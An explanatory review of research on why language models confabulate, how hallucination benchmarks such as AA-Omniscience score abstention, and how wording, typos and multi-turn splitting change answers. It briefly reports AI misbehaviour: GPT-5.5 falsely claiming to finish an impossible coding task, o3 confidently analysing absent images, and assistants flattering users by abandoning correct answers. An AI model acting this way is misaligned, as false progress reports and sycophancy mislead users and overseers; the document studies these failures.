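Adding the check lowers every score on ordinary accuracy but raises them all when there is a penalty for wrong answers. This supports the claim that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard. It is weaker evidence for telling models the penalty, because the check also improved all four scores when the testers applied the same penalty without telling the models. To get an improvement at a penalty of zero, where abstaining makes no sense, the testers replaced the check with one that picks the better of two answers.

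Even without the check, telling the models about the penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. A model can use the scoring rule to decide when to answer only if it can estimate its own chance of being right.

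The experiment also did not train any model. It shows that a different scoring rule would change which version of a system looks best, but not that developers would then build systems that confabulate less. *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI's own summary of the research, says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. No one has measured how strong those incentives are, and a developer can train a model to abstain and accept a lower place on a leaderboard.

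OpenAI seems to have done something like this with GPT-5-mini while the main benchmarks still gave no credit for abstaining. The model's abstentions were also well chosen. When testers told it that wrong answers carried no penalty and that it should make its best guess, it declined only 1.5% of the questions. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, and its share of wrong answers rose from 20.8% to 76.7%. So by abstaining in the ordinary setting, it gave up about 6 right answers per 100 questions and avoided about 56 wrong ones. This weakens the view that benchmarks have to change before models can improve, though other developers may not accept the same loss of accuracy. Some newer benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers.

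A further difficulty is that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before answering. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions without such a rule are closer to ordinary use. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt states a penalty for wrong answers and still guess when a lawyer asks for precedents. The right threshold also depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which somebody has to judge. A wrong guess about what an acronym stands for does less harm than one about how many people an elevator can carry.

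### What "inevitable" means in the computability proof

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu and colleagues, 2024) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, it counts any disagreement between a model and the correct answer as a hallucination, and proves that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) gives a version of the proof that uses diagonalisation.

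The technique starts from two numbered lists, one of models and one of questions. It then constructs a hypothetical world in which the right answer to question 1 differs from model 1's answer, the right answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. In that world, every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. Further training doesn't help, because the list already includes every later state of every model. A second model that corrects the first doesn't help either, since it is on the list too.

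Mohsin and colleagues also state that each model errs on infinitely many questions. Their printed proof has a slip, because its formula assigns each model only one question when it should assign infinitely many. An easy repair is to go through the models in the order 1, then 1 and 2, then 1, 2 and 3, and so on, each time making the right answer to the next question differ from that model's answer.

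"Inevitable" here means that for any such list of models, there is some set of right answers for which every model on the list gets at least one question wrong. The proof gives no error rate for the questions people actually ask, and even infinitely many failures can be a vanishing share of all possible questions. It also constructs the right answers specifically to contradict the models, so it doesn't imply that a model must get the capital of Australia wrong. The proof counts "I don't know" as a failure because it differs from the right answer. Kalai and colleagues treat it as valid, so their claim that models can avoid confabulation doesn't contradict the result of Xu and colleagues.

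A related argument starts from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no will therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it were wrong in only finitely many, a programmer could add a table of corrections and obtain the program that Turing proved impossible. Mohsin and colleagues list "Will this loop terminate?" as an everyday question of this type. But many loops are easy to analyse, and a model that may decline to answer does not have to guess about the others.

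### When a model has the facts and still gets it wrong

The statistical theory treats the model as a black box. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, published in March 2025 by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how groups of internal signals in Claude 3.5 Haiku influenced one another on particular requests. One group, active by default, favoured a reply that the model could not answer. When the request contained a familiar name, such as that of the basketball player Michael Jordan, other signals suppressed this group and the model answered. For an invented name, Michael Batkin, the group stayed active and the model replied that it did not know. When the researchers artificially switched on the signals for a familiar name, the model answered that Batkin played chess.

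This suggests that some confabulations arise when a name is familiar enough to suppress the default even though the model has little information about the person. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. The intervention with Batkin is good evidence that these signals influence the answer, because changing the signals changed the answer. But the evidence comes from one model and a small number of requests, and it does not show what share of false answers arise this way.

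A model can also answer a question wrongly even when it can supply all the facts needed. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that a common association from training can outweigh the detail that determines the answer. In one of their examples, the question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, since that is the usual advice for short distances, even though the car has to be at the car wash to be washed.

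The main test used 2,925 descriptions that each fitted two similar scientists until an added fact ruled one out. The models had to pick the right name without searching the web. They also answered separate questions about the deciding fact for each scientist. Error rates in the main test ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37.2% for a version of DeepSeek V3.2 that did not reason in writing first. Claude Sonnet 4.6, with little time to reason, was wrong 23.9% of the time, and in 61% of those cases it had answered both separate questions correctly. For every model, at most 5.5% of the errors in the main test came with wrong answers to both separate questions.

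When the request included the two scientists' profiles, most of the errors disappeared, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning setting made none. This fits the idea that the models had more trouble recalling the right fact when they needed it than comparing facts they were given. More reasoning time helped Claude and DeepSeek considerably and GPT-5.2 a little, but Gemini did slightly worse with it. Gemini had helped to write the questions, so its low error rate may not be fairly comparable with the others'.

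The evidence for the proposed cause is weaker. Hu and colleagues could not inspect the training data to count how often each association appeared. They did test a simple version of the idea, that models prefer the more famous scientist, but every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. They conclude that specific associations, such as one between a person and a prize, must be responsible, but their results don't establish this. They describe their evidence as behavioural, and the test did not give models the option to abstain.

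These errors are hard for the usual detectors to spot. In a test with a small Llama model, Hu and colleagues measured how often a detector rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing would score 0.5. Semantic entropy, Farquhar and colleagues' method of checking whether the meaning of an answer varies between runs, scored 0.53. Many of the wrong answers were confident, so the two-answer check would probably miss them too. A detector that compared the answer with both scientists' profiles scored 0.99, but it had access to the facts.

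### Training models to abstain or to state their confidence

Post-training can reduce or increase confabulation. According to Kalai and colleagues, training on human preferences, in which people compare replies and the developer rewards the kind they prefer, has reduced some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But people also tend to prefer replies that agree with them. Müller and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues that found systematic flattery of this kind in five AI assistants. A model trained this way may give up a correct answer when a user objects, or confirm a false one when the user seems to want it. If raters also prefer a definite answer to "I don't know" and cannot easily check that answer, their ratings would reward guessing, as an accuracy score does.

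Teaching a model the missing facts is not straightforward. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments by Gekhman and colleagues in which further training on new information at first reduced false answers and later increased them. Even if such training worked, it would not cover facts that nobody has recorded.

Another approach is to reward a model for being honest about its doubts. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models to give a confidence figure with each answer. Their reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between that result and the stated confidence, q. If the answer has a chance c of being right, the expected reward is

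c − c(1−q)² − (1−c)q²

The expected reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals its chance of being right, c. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence, but only 0.20 if it states 100%. When q equals c, the expected reward is c², which rises with c, so the model still does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. In experiments, this training improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on kinds of questions outside the training set. Ordinary training, which rewards only whether the answer is right, made calibration worse.

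Developers can also train a model to abstain by using the scoring rule with a penalty as the reward during training. They then have to choose a confidence threshold, and a higher one withholds more wrong answers but also more right ones. Showing a confidence figure with each answer leaves that choice to the user, but the user still sees the false answers. Kalai and colleagues point out that a model could answer every question wrongly and still be perfectly calibrated if it gave each answer a confidence of 0%. They would often prefer such a model to withhold the answer, because some users disregard warnings. Schwartz kept relying on *Varghese* after his own search failed to find it, so a low confidence figure beside the case might not have stopped him.

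## Measuring confabulation when a model may decline to answer

AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that deducts a point for a wrong answer but not for "I don't know". Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, published it in November 2025, two months after Kalai and colleagues criticised tests that reward guessing. Because models may decline to answer, the results can distinguish a model that knows little from one that makes things up. The test's three measures often rank the same models differently.

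### Questions and grading

The original question set in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated system built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, such as official software documentation. It tested them on models from several companies to check that they were hard enough, and it reworded or dropped ambiguous ones. For instance, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many possible answers, so the system narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

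Models answer from memory, without documents or a search tool. The instructions ask for just the answer and add that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. Another language model then compares each reply with the reference answer and gives it one of four grades. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place:

- "24.8" is correct.
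- "25" is partially correct, because it is accurate but not detailed enough.
- "28.0" is incorrect.
- "I'm not certain of the exact value" counts as not attempted.

The test's instructions don't state the penalty for a wrong answer, although Kalai and colleagues recommend doing so. The penalty is one point, so answering raises a model's expected score when it is more than 50% confident. A cautious model that declines to answer at 60% confidence is following its instructions but can expect a lower score than if it answered.

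Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that all the questions are in English, that many sources come from English-speaking countries, and that questions written by GPT-5 may suit models of the same family.

### Why the three measures disagree

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partially correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. Then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

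net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not correct, which is different from the share of all answers that are wrong. A net score of zero means the model gave as many wrong answers as right ones.

As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the ranking on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. It answered about 79 − 67 = 12% of the questions wrongly. In total, 21% of its responses were not correct, so its hallucination rate is about 12/21, or 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon (medium reasoning) and Gemini 4 Argon (high reasoning), have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%.

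Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, adds that Carbon answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. Three settings of Fable 5.2 hold the top places by net score, with 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's net score is at most 64 and its accuracy can't be much above 66%. These limits are enough for a comparison.

| Per 100 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | Gemini 4 Carbon (Medium) |
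|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79 | 45 to 66 |
| Incorrect | 12 | 1.4 to 2.3 |
| Declined or partially correct | 9 | 33 to 53 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4.2% |
| Net score | 67 | 43 to 64 |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | 13% | 2% to 5% |

The last row is not one of the test's measures, but it is probably what most people want to know about an answer they have been given. About one in eight of Fable 5.2's answers is wrong. Anyone who mistook the 57% for the share of wrong answers would think the model several times less reliable than it is. Voss makes this mistake with Carbon, writing that it hallucinates on 4.2% of factual questions, when the real figure is about 2%.

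A low hallucination rate also doesn't show that a model knows much. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that presumably declines most of the questions. A model that declined all of them would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero. In November 2025, that net score would have put it fourth among the 36 models that Jackson and colleagues tested.

Artificial Analysis weights accuracy and hallucination rate differently again in its Intelligence Index, an overall ranking of models. It says that accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. With those weights, Carbon would score higher than Fable 5.2 if Carbon's accuracy were above about 53%, even though its net score is lower.

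### Who should prefer which model

Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the two are equal, Fable 5.2 is better, since its score of 67 is higher than any Carbon could have. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, Fable 5.2 scores 79 − 4 × 12 = 31, while Carbon scores at least 36 and perhaps as much as 60. Carbon becomes the better model once the ratio of harm to good passes a point somewhere between 1.2 and 3.5, depending on Carbon's exact accuracy.

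A programmer who wants the name of a function can try the answer at once, and a wrong name will usually produce an error message. Fable 5.2 would suit that programmer, because it answers more questions and its mistakes do little harm. Carbon's behaviour is better for somebody who will pass the answer on without checking it. Voss reports that the consultancy Deloitte Australia had to refund part of a government contract worth about A$440,000 after its review was found to contain fabricated academic citations and an invented quotation.

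A model that readily declines to answer is also useful in a system with a search tool, since "I don't know" can trigger a search. Jackson and colleagues recommend this use for models with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate. Their example is Claude 4.5 Haiku, which got 16% of the questions right but had a hallucination rate of 26%, well below its rivals' rates.

The overall scores may also mislead people who work in a single field. In the November 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities. GPT-5.1 had the best in business, and xAI's Grok 4 in health and the sciences. Not everyone can choose Carbon, because Google had still not released it to the public in mid-November 2026.

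### Version 1.1 and the older scores

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the original test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It dropped questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version.

Suppose a model answers 4,000 of the original 6,000 questions correctly and 1,500 incorrectly, and abstains on the other 500. Its accuracy is 67%, its net score 42 and its hallucination rate 75%. If the testers drop 2,000 questions that it always gets right, its accuracy falls to 50% and its net score to 12.5, although the model hasn't changed. The hallucination rate stays at 75% because it counts only the questions that the model didn't answer correctly. In practice, the new and corrected questions can shift that rate too, so no measure is comparable between the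 two versions.

Fable 5.2 scored 79% on version 1.1, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, scored 67% on the original test. These scores aren't directly comparable because version 1.1 is harder for most models, so the real improvement is probably greater than 12 points.

### Did models learn to abstain as they learned more?

The original test ran for almost a year. When it came out, only three models had more right answers than wrong ones. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%, but GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, or about half of all the questions. Claude 4.1 Opus was slightly less accurate but had the best net score, 4.8. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the announcement of the test, gives Claude's hallucination rate as 48%.

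Later that month, Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat the previous highest accuracy by 14 points. But its hallucination rate was 88%, the same as the older Gemini 2.5 models, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The table shows some of the leading models since then. It uses rankings from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page in early 2026 and the Artificial Analysis page that spring, and a comparison of two Claude models by Artificial Analysis (2026). The figures for wrong answers, and the hallucination rates of Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, are calculated from the other figures.

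| Model, original test | Accuracy | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus (November 2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 53% | 41% | 88% | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (early 2026) | 55% | 22% | 49% | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (spring 2026) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 65% | 22% | 64% | 43 |
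| Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | 67% | 24% | 73% | 43 |

The highest accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in ten months. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that a new grading model in August 2026 had only a small effect on scores, so most of the gain should be real. The hallucination rate shows no such trend. Gemini 3.1 Pro was hardly more accurate than Gemini 3 Pro but gave about half as many wrong answers. Fable 5.1 was slightly more accurate than Fable 5 but declined to answer less often, and its extra wrong answers offset its extra right ones, so its net score did not change.

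Anthropic's models gave fewer wrong answers over the year because they knew more, even though they guessed more often when they didn't know. If Fable 5.1 had kept Claude 4.1 Opus's 48% hallucination rate, it would have answered about 16% of the questions wrongly instead of 24%. The comparison isn't perfectly fair, because the questions Fable 5.1 could not answer were different from, and probably harder than, the ones Claude 4.1 Opus could not answer.

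Google's hallucination rate, by contrast, fell from 49% with Gemini 3.1 Pro to about 4% with Gemini 4 Argon. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the newer model's gains partly to this drop. The change in benchmark version is unlikely to explain it, because Fable 5.2's rate on the new questions is still 57%. Abstention seems to depend on what each developer chooses to train for and has not come automatically with more knowledge.

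### Answering about an image that isn't there

Every question in AA-Omniscience has an answer that the model might know. In a simpler 2025 test, OpenAI asked models about images that it had removed from the request. Knowing more doesn't help here, because the only good reply is that there is no image. OpenAI's o3 gave a confident answer 86.7% of the time, according to Hetzscholdt, in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, an October 2026 essay whose stated author is the AI model Claude. GPT-5, also from 2025, did so 9% of the time.

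That 9% is the newest comparable figure, but it is too old to describe the models of late 2026. Other results suggest progress on this kind of honesty has been uneven. In an outside test with an impossible programming task, the later GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had completed the work in 29% of samples. That test involved no images, so it doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 would do worse than GPT-5 on the original test.

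The essay calls the image result a "deception rate", but the result alone doesn't show an aim to deceive. A request to summarise "the attached quarterly report" makes a model likely to write a typical summary of one, whether or not it received the report.

Something similar can happen in ordinary use when an upload fails. A scanned PDF may contain no readable text, a long file may be cut off, or a link may lead to a login page. If the surrounding software gives no error message, the model may make up a summary based on the file name and the user's request. The user is unlikely to notice, because they wanted the summary to avoid reading the document. One remedy that doesn't require a better model is for the software to report how much of the file it passed on, so that the user sees "0 of 60 pages" before reading any summary.

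### Summaries and answers from supplied documents

A model that has the document faces a different task from the one in AA-Omniscience. It doesn't need to remember a company's revenue if the figure is on page 3, but it can still attach the figure to the wrong year or explain a rise in revenue with a cause the document never mentions. A model with a poor memory may copy more carefully than one with an excellent memory that mixes in facts from elsewhere. Even a true addition is an error if the user asked only for what the document contains.

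Vectara, a company that sells search software, publishes a ranking of how often models add unsupported material when they summarise a text. Voss reports that in the July 2026 update, GPT 5.4 did so in 7% of its summaries, a model from the French company Mistral in 5% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 3.3%.

Gemini 2.5 Flash had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience in November 2025, one of the worst, yet it was the best of these three at summarising. The two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other makes no sense. But rejecting the model for summaries because of the 88% would have been a poor choice.

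Vectara's rates are for simple summaries, and longer professional work gives a model more room for error. Artificial Analysis runs two tests on such work that treat invented material differently. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks based on 4,592 pages of documents. A language model grades each answer against a list of criteria without access to the documents, so it could miss an invented detail that no criterion covers. Harvey LAB-AA has 120 legal tasks, and its graders check the finished work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

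## How rewording a request changes the answer

Every token of a request affects the answer, and a small typo can change the tokens a lot. "Headache" may be one token, whereas "haedache" splits into fragments that seldom appear together in the training text. Layout also affects the answer. A line that starts with "Question:" and ends with lettered options usually comes from an exam, while an unpunctuated lower-case message usually comes from a chat or forum, where different replies tend to follow.

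Suppose a model has to decide whether a restaurant review is positive or negative. These two requests differ only in form:

```
Review: The soup was cold. || Answer:
```

```
REVIEW: The soup was cold.
ANSWER:
```

A person would give the same answer to both, and so would most models in a case this clear. But a model might label a mixed review positive in one layout and negative in the other.

### Layout, names and irrelevant details

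Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured how much a prompt's layout alone can change a model's accuracy. They wrote rules that generate equivalent layouts by changing separators, spacing, capitals and how options are numbered. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they drew ten layouts at random and calculated the spread, which is the accuracy with the best layout minus the accuracy with the worst.

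The median spread was 7.5 percentage points across several sizes of Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of another open model, Falcon. On one task, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 varied by 76 points. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Spreads were also large for larger models and for models trained to follow instructions. No layout suited every model. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models led the other by at least two points, changing the layout reversed that lead about 14% of the time.

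A year later, in *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues at Apple (2024) turned 100 school mathematics problems from a popular benchmark into templates. They generated 50 versions of each problem, with different names and numbers but the same method of solution. This gave them 50 tests of 100 problems each, which they used to test 25 models. Google's small Gemma2-9B scored over 12 percentage points higher on its best test than on its worst. Changing the names caused less variation in scores than changing the numbers.

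Of the 25 models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions, possibly because the originals had leaked into the training data. The drop was negligible for GPT-4o, the strongest general-purpose OpenAI model in the test.

Adding irrelevant details lowered accuracy much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, because the smaller kiwis still count. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five and answered 185. Accuracy on such problems fell for every model, and by over 65% for Microsoft's Phi-3-mini. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra detail, usually didn't help.

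Mirzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models were copying patterns of reasoning from their training data rather than really reasoning. A milder explanation is that school problems rarely contain irrelevant numbers, so the models have learned to use every number they are given. The mistake is a problem either way, because messages from customers and patients are full of irrelevant details.

### Typos and tone in patients' messages

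Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues at MIT (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, tested whether such details change medical advice. They used 61 invented cancer patients, each with a case summary and a question, and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on the patient's sex. They then changed each message in nine ways that should make no medical difference, such as adding typos or putting everything in capitals. They made five of the changes with simple rules and the other four with a small language model, Llama-3-8B. The model's changes included rewriting the message in an uncertain tone or a more dramatic, "colourful" one.

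GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and a medical model called Palmyra-Med each answered every message three times. Llama-3-8B then read each reply and recorded whether it recommended that the patient manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

Models sometimes change their advice even when the message stays the same. The researchers therefore also sent the original messages again, and subtracted how often the advice changed then from how often it changed after each alteration. The table shows the difference for the advice on managing at home. The last column covers only patients who clinicians thought needed more care.

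| Change to the message | Advice changed (percentage points) | Patient wrongly switched to managing at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Colourful tone | 12.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 3.3 |
| Typos | 7.0 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.9 |

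The colourful messages had the largest effect, but this effect is the hardest to interpret because the rewritten messages were longer, and a model that makes a complaint sound more dramatic may also change how serious it seems. Capitals and extra spaces don't change the words, so their smaller effects are better evidence of brittleness.

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, which is compatible with the table if rewording also corrected other answers. Suppose rewording causes a model to send home five patients who need a doctor, and also to correct five other pieces of advice. The accuracy score stays the same, although five people are now worse off. An evaluator who looked only at accuracy would conclude that the wording made no difference.

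After the researchers added extra spaces, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed all signs of gender and grouped the patients by the gender the model guessed.

In a further test, the models diagnosed 1,333 cases, mostly from practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. Each of seven changes to the text lowered accuracy, by about 7 points on average. Accuracy fell by 7.6 points when the model questioned a simulated patient over several turns and by 7.5 when it received the whole case at once, which gives little support to Gourabathina and colleagues' conclusion that the problem is worse in conversation. Oddly, changes as different as capitals and a swapped gender had almost the same effect. If the models had seen the exam questions in training, any change to the familiar text might have lowered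 their accuracy, as with the mathematics problems.

Doctors may also respond to a patient's tone, so a fair assessment of the models requires a comparison with doctors. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides cases with altered gender, style and format for comparing the treatment choices of models and clinicians.

### One request spread over several messages

People often explain what they want a little at a time. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what this does to the answer. In one of their problems, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. The models received such problems in three forms:

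- One message with the original wording.
- One message with the same facts as a list of short statements.
- Several messages with one statement in each, beginning with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?"

The list serves as a check because it uses the same short statements as the split version. If a model succeeds with the list but fails the split version, the way the researchers broke up the text can't be the cause. In the split version, a model that has been given the rate of 20 an hour and the target of 60 can already answer "three hours". It then has to abandon that answer when it is given the information about melting.

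The experiment covered 600 requests of six kinds: programming, database queries, tool calls, school mathematics, captions for tables and summaries of documents. Another language model played the user and chose which statement to reveal next. The researchers ran each request ten times in each form on 15 models, which produced more than 200,000 conversations.

On average, models kept 95% of their original score with the list and 61% with the split version. With the split version, Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the best models at the time, fell from 97% to 68% on programming and from 98% to 36% on tool calls.

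#### Lost ability or lost reliability

A lower average could mean that a model can no longer do the task, or that it still can but does so less often. Laban and Hayashi used the ten runs of each request to separate the two. Each run has a score from 0 to 100, and

aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude measures how well a model does on a good run, and unreliability measures the gap between a good run and a bad one. Splitting the request lowered aptitude by 16% on average but raised unreliability by 112%. The researchers conclude that the models keep most of their ability but become much less reliable.

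The conclusion is fair, but the measure of ability is generous. Four of the six kinds of task are pass or fail, so every run scores either 0 or 100. With percentiles calculated in the usual way, the results for one request look like this:

| Successful runs out of 10 | Average score | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 | 100 |
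| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A model that succeeds twice in ten attempts has the same aptitude as one that always succeeds. The result means that models could still answer most split requests on a lucky run. This is a good reason to try again after a failure, but it is little help to someone who has one conversation and can't tell whether the answer is right.

#### Why models lose their way

The transcripts suggested several causes. Models proposed full solutions too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They relied too much on their own earlier attempts and gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. Long replies added to the problem because they contained more assumptions, which the model could later confuse with the user's request. The two reasoning models in the test, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others, and their replies were 33% longer.

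In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a request into just two messages was enough to cause the problem. But translation did not get worse when the text arrived two sentences at a time. Each sentence can be translated more or less separately, so a later message doesn't make the earlier work wrong.

Laban and Hayashi tried two simple repairs on four of the tasks. The user either repeats everything in a final message or repeats all the earlier messages in each new one. The table shows average scores.

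| Model | One message | Split | Split, repeated at the end | Split, repeated every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 87 | 50 | 67 | 62 |
| GPT-4o | 93 | 59 | 77 | 65 |

Both repairs helped, but software can't easily apply the more effective one because it can't predict which message will be the user's last. Even with the full request in the final message, GPT-4o scored 16 points lower than when it received that request alone, apparently because the earlier attempts in the context still lowered its score.

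Lowering the temperature did not solve the problem either. It cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 18 to 3 for requests in one message, but unreliability for split requests stayed at about 30 even when the assistant and the simulated user both ran at temperature zero, because small early differences can still grow.

#### Whether the user is to blame

The simulated user never objected to a wrong guess. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) regard this as the central problem. They argue that guessing early is a sensible response to an incomplete request, since training rewards models for being helpful and people dislike too many questions. The model then treats the user's next message as approval of its guess. In their view, bigger models will not fix this, because the conversation doesn't contain the information needed to work out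 what the user means.

That argument works for the early messages but less well for the last one. By then the user has supplied every fact, and models do well when given the same facts in a list. It may still be unclear whether the user accepted the assumptions in the model's earlier answers.

Liu and colleagues propose putting a second model, a mediator, between the user and the assistant. The mediator rewrites the conversation so far as one complete instruction and follows guidelines drawn from earlier failures, for example that a user who has not approved a solution is probably not satisfied with it. In their tests, which included OpenAI's GPT-5.2, adding the mediator recovered much of the lost performance.

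### How much of the sensitivity comes from the marking

Some of the measured sensitivity may come from how researchers mark the answers. Suppose the right option is "B. Paris". A model might reply "B" to one wording and "The capital is Paris" to another, and a program that looks for the letter B will mark the second reply wrong. Other tests compare the probabilities that the model gives to the options, without using a written reply. Those probabilities can also depend on the layout, even if the model would have answered correctly in its own words.

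Hua, Tang and colleagues tested this explanation in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025). They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, each in 12 wordings. They marked the answers once with the traditional automatic method and once by having a language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer.

On a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 wordings under the traditional method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to half a point when a language model judged the answers instead. The ranking of four open models also became much more consistent across wordings, with average agreement rising from about 0.3 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. The two methods gave similar results for mathematics, where the traditional method already recognised equivalent expressions.

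This is a serious objection to the early work on layout. Sclar and colleagues mostly scored models by comparing the probabilities of the options, one of the methods Hua and colleagues criticise. Their 76-point spread is therefore poor evidence of how much a user's results would vary.

A model's average score can stay the same across wordings while its answers to individual questions change. If it gets questions 1 to 8 out of ten right with one wording and questions 3 to 10 right with another, it scores 80% both times, although four of the ten results have changed. Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to a sample of 50 questions from each benchmark. On 27% of the questions overall, the answer was right with some wordings and wrong with others. The figure was 12% for short factual questions, 32% for competition mathematics and 48% for a difficult science test. The researchers present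 these results as evidence of stability. They may be right for comparing average scores, but someone asking a single hard question has more reason to worry about the wording.

The other findings also survive the objection fairly well:

- The kiwi error is visible in the models' written working, so marking can't explain it.
- In the study of patients' messages, a language model interpreted the replies. It may have made mistakes of its own, but it wasn't looking for an exact phrase.
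- For split requests, the researchers ran the code and database queries that the models wrote. They also inspected several hundred conversations by hand and found errors in the simulation that put the model at a disadvantage in fewer than 2% of them.

### Retests on newer models

In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) repeated many of the older tests on newer models. They altered questions from six multiple-choice benchmarks in four broad ways. The table shows how many points each model lost, on average, under the most harmful change of each type. Padding means extra spaces, line breaks or quotation marks around the question.

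| Model | Typos and other changes to words | Padding | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Romanou and colleagues conclude that the leading commercial models are about as sensitive as the open ones. That holds for changes to words but not for padding, which lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than 2 points and the smallest Llama's by almost 22. The best models seem to have become much less sensitive to layout, but typos still lower their scores. The figures for typos overstate the effect of an ordinary slip because they take the worst of several kinds of damage. On one large benchmark, typos alone lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about 2 points.

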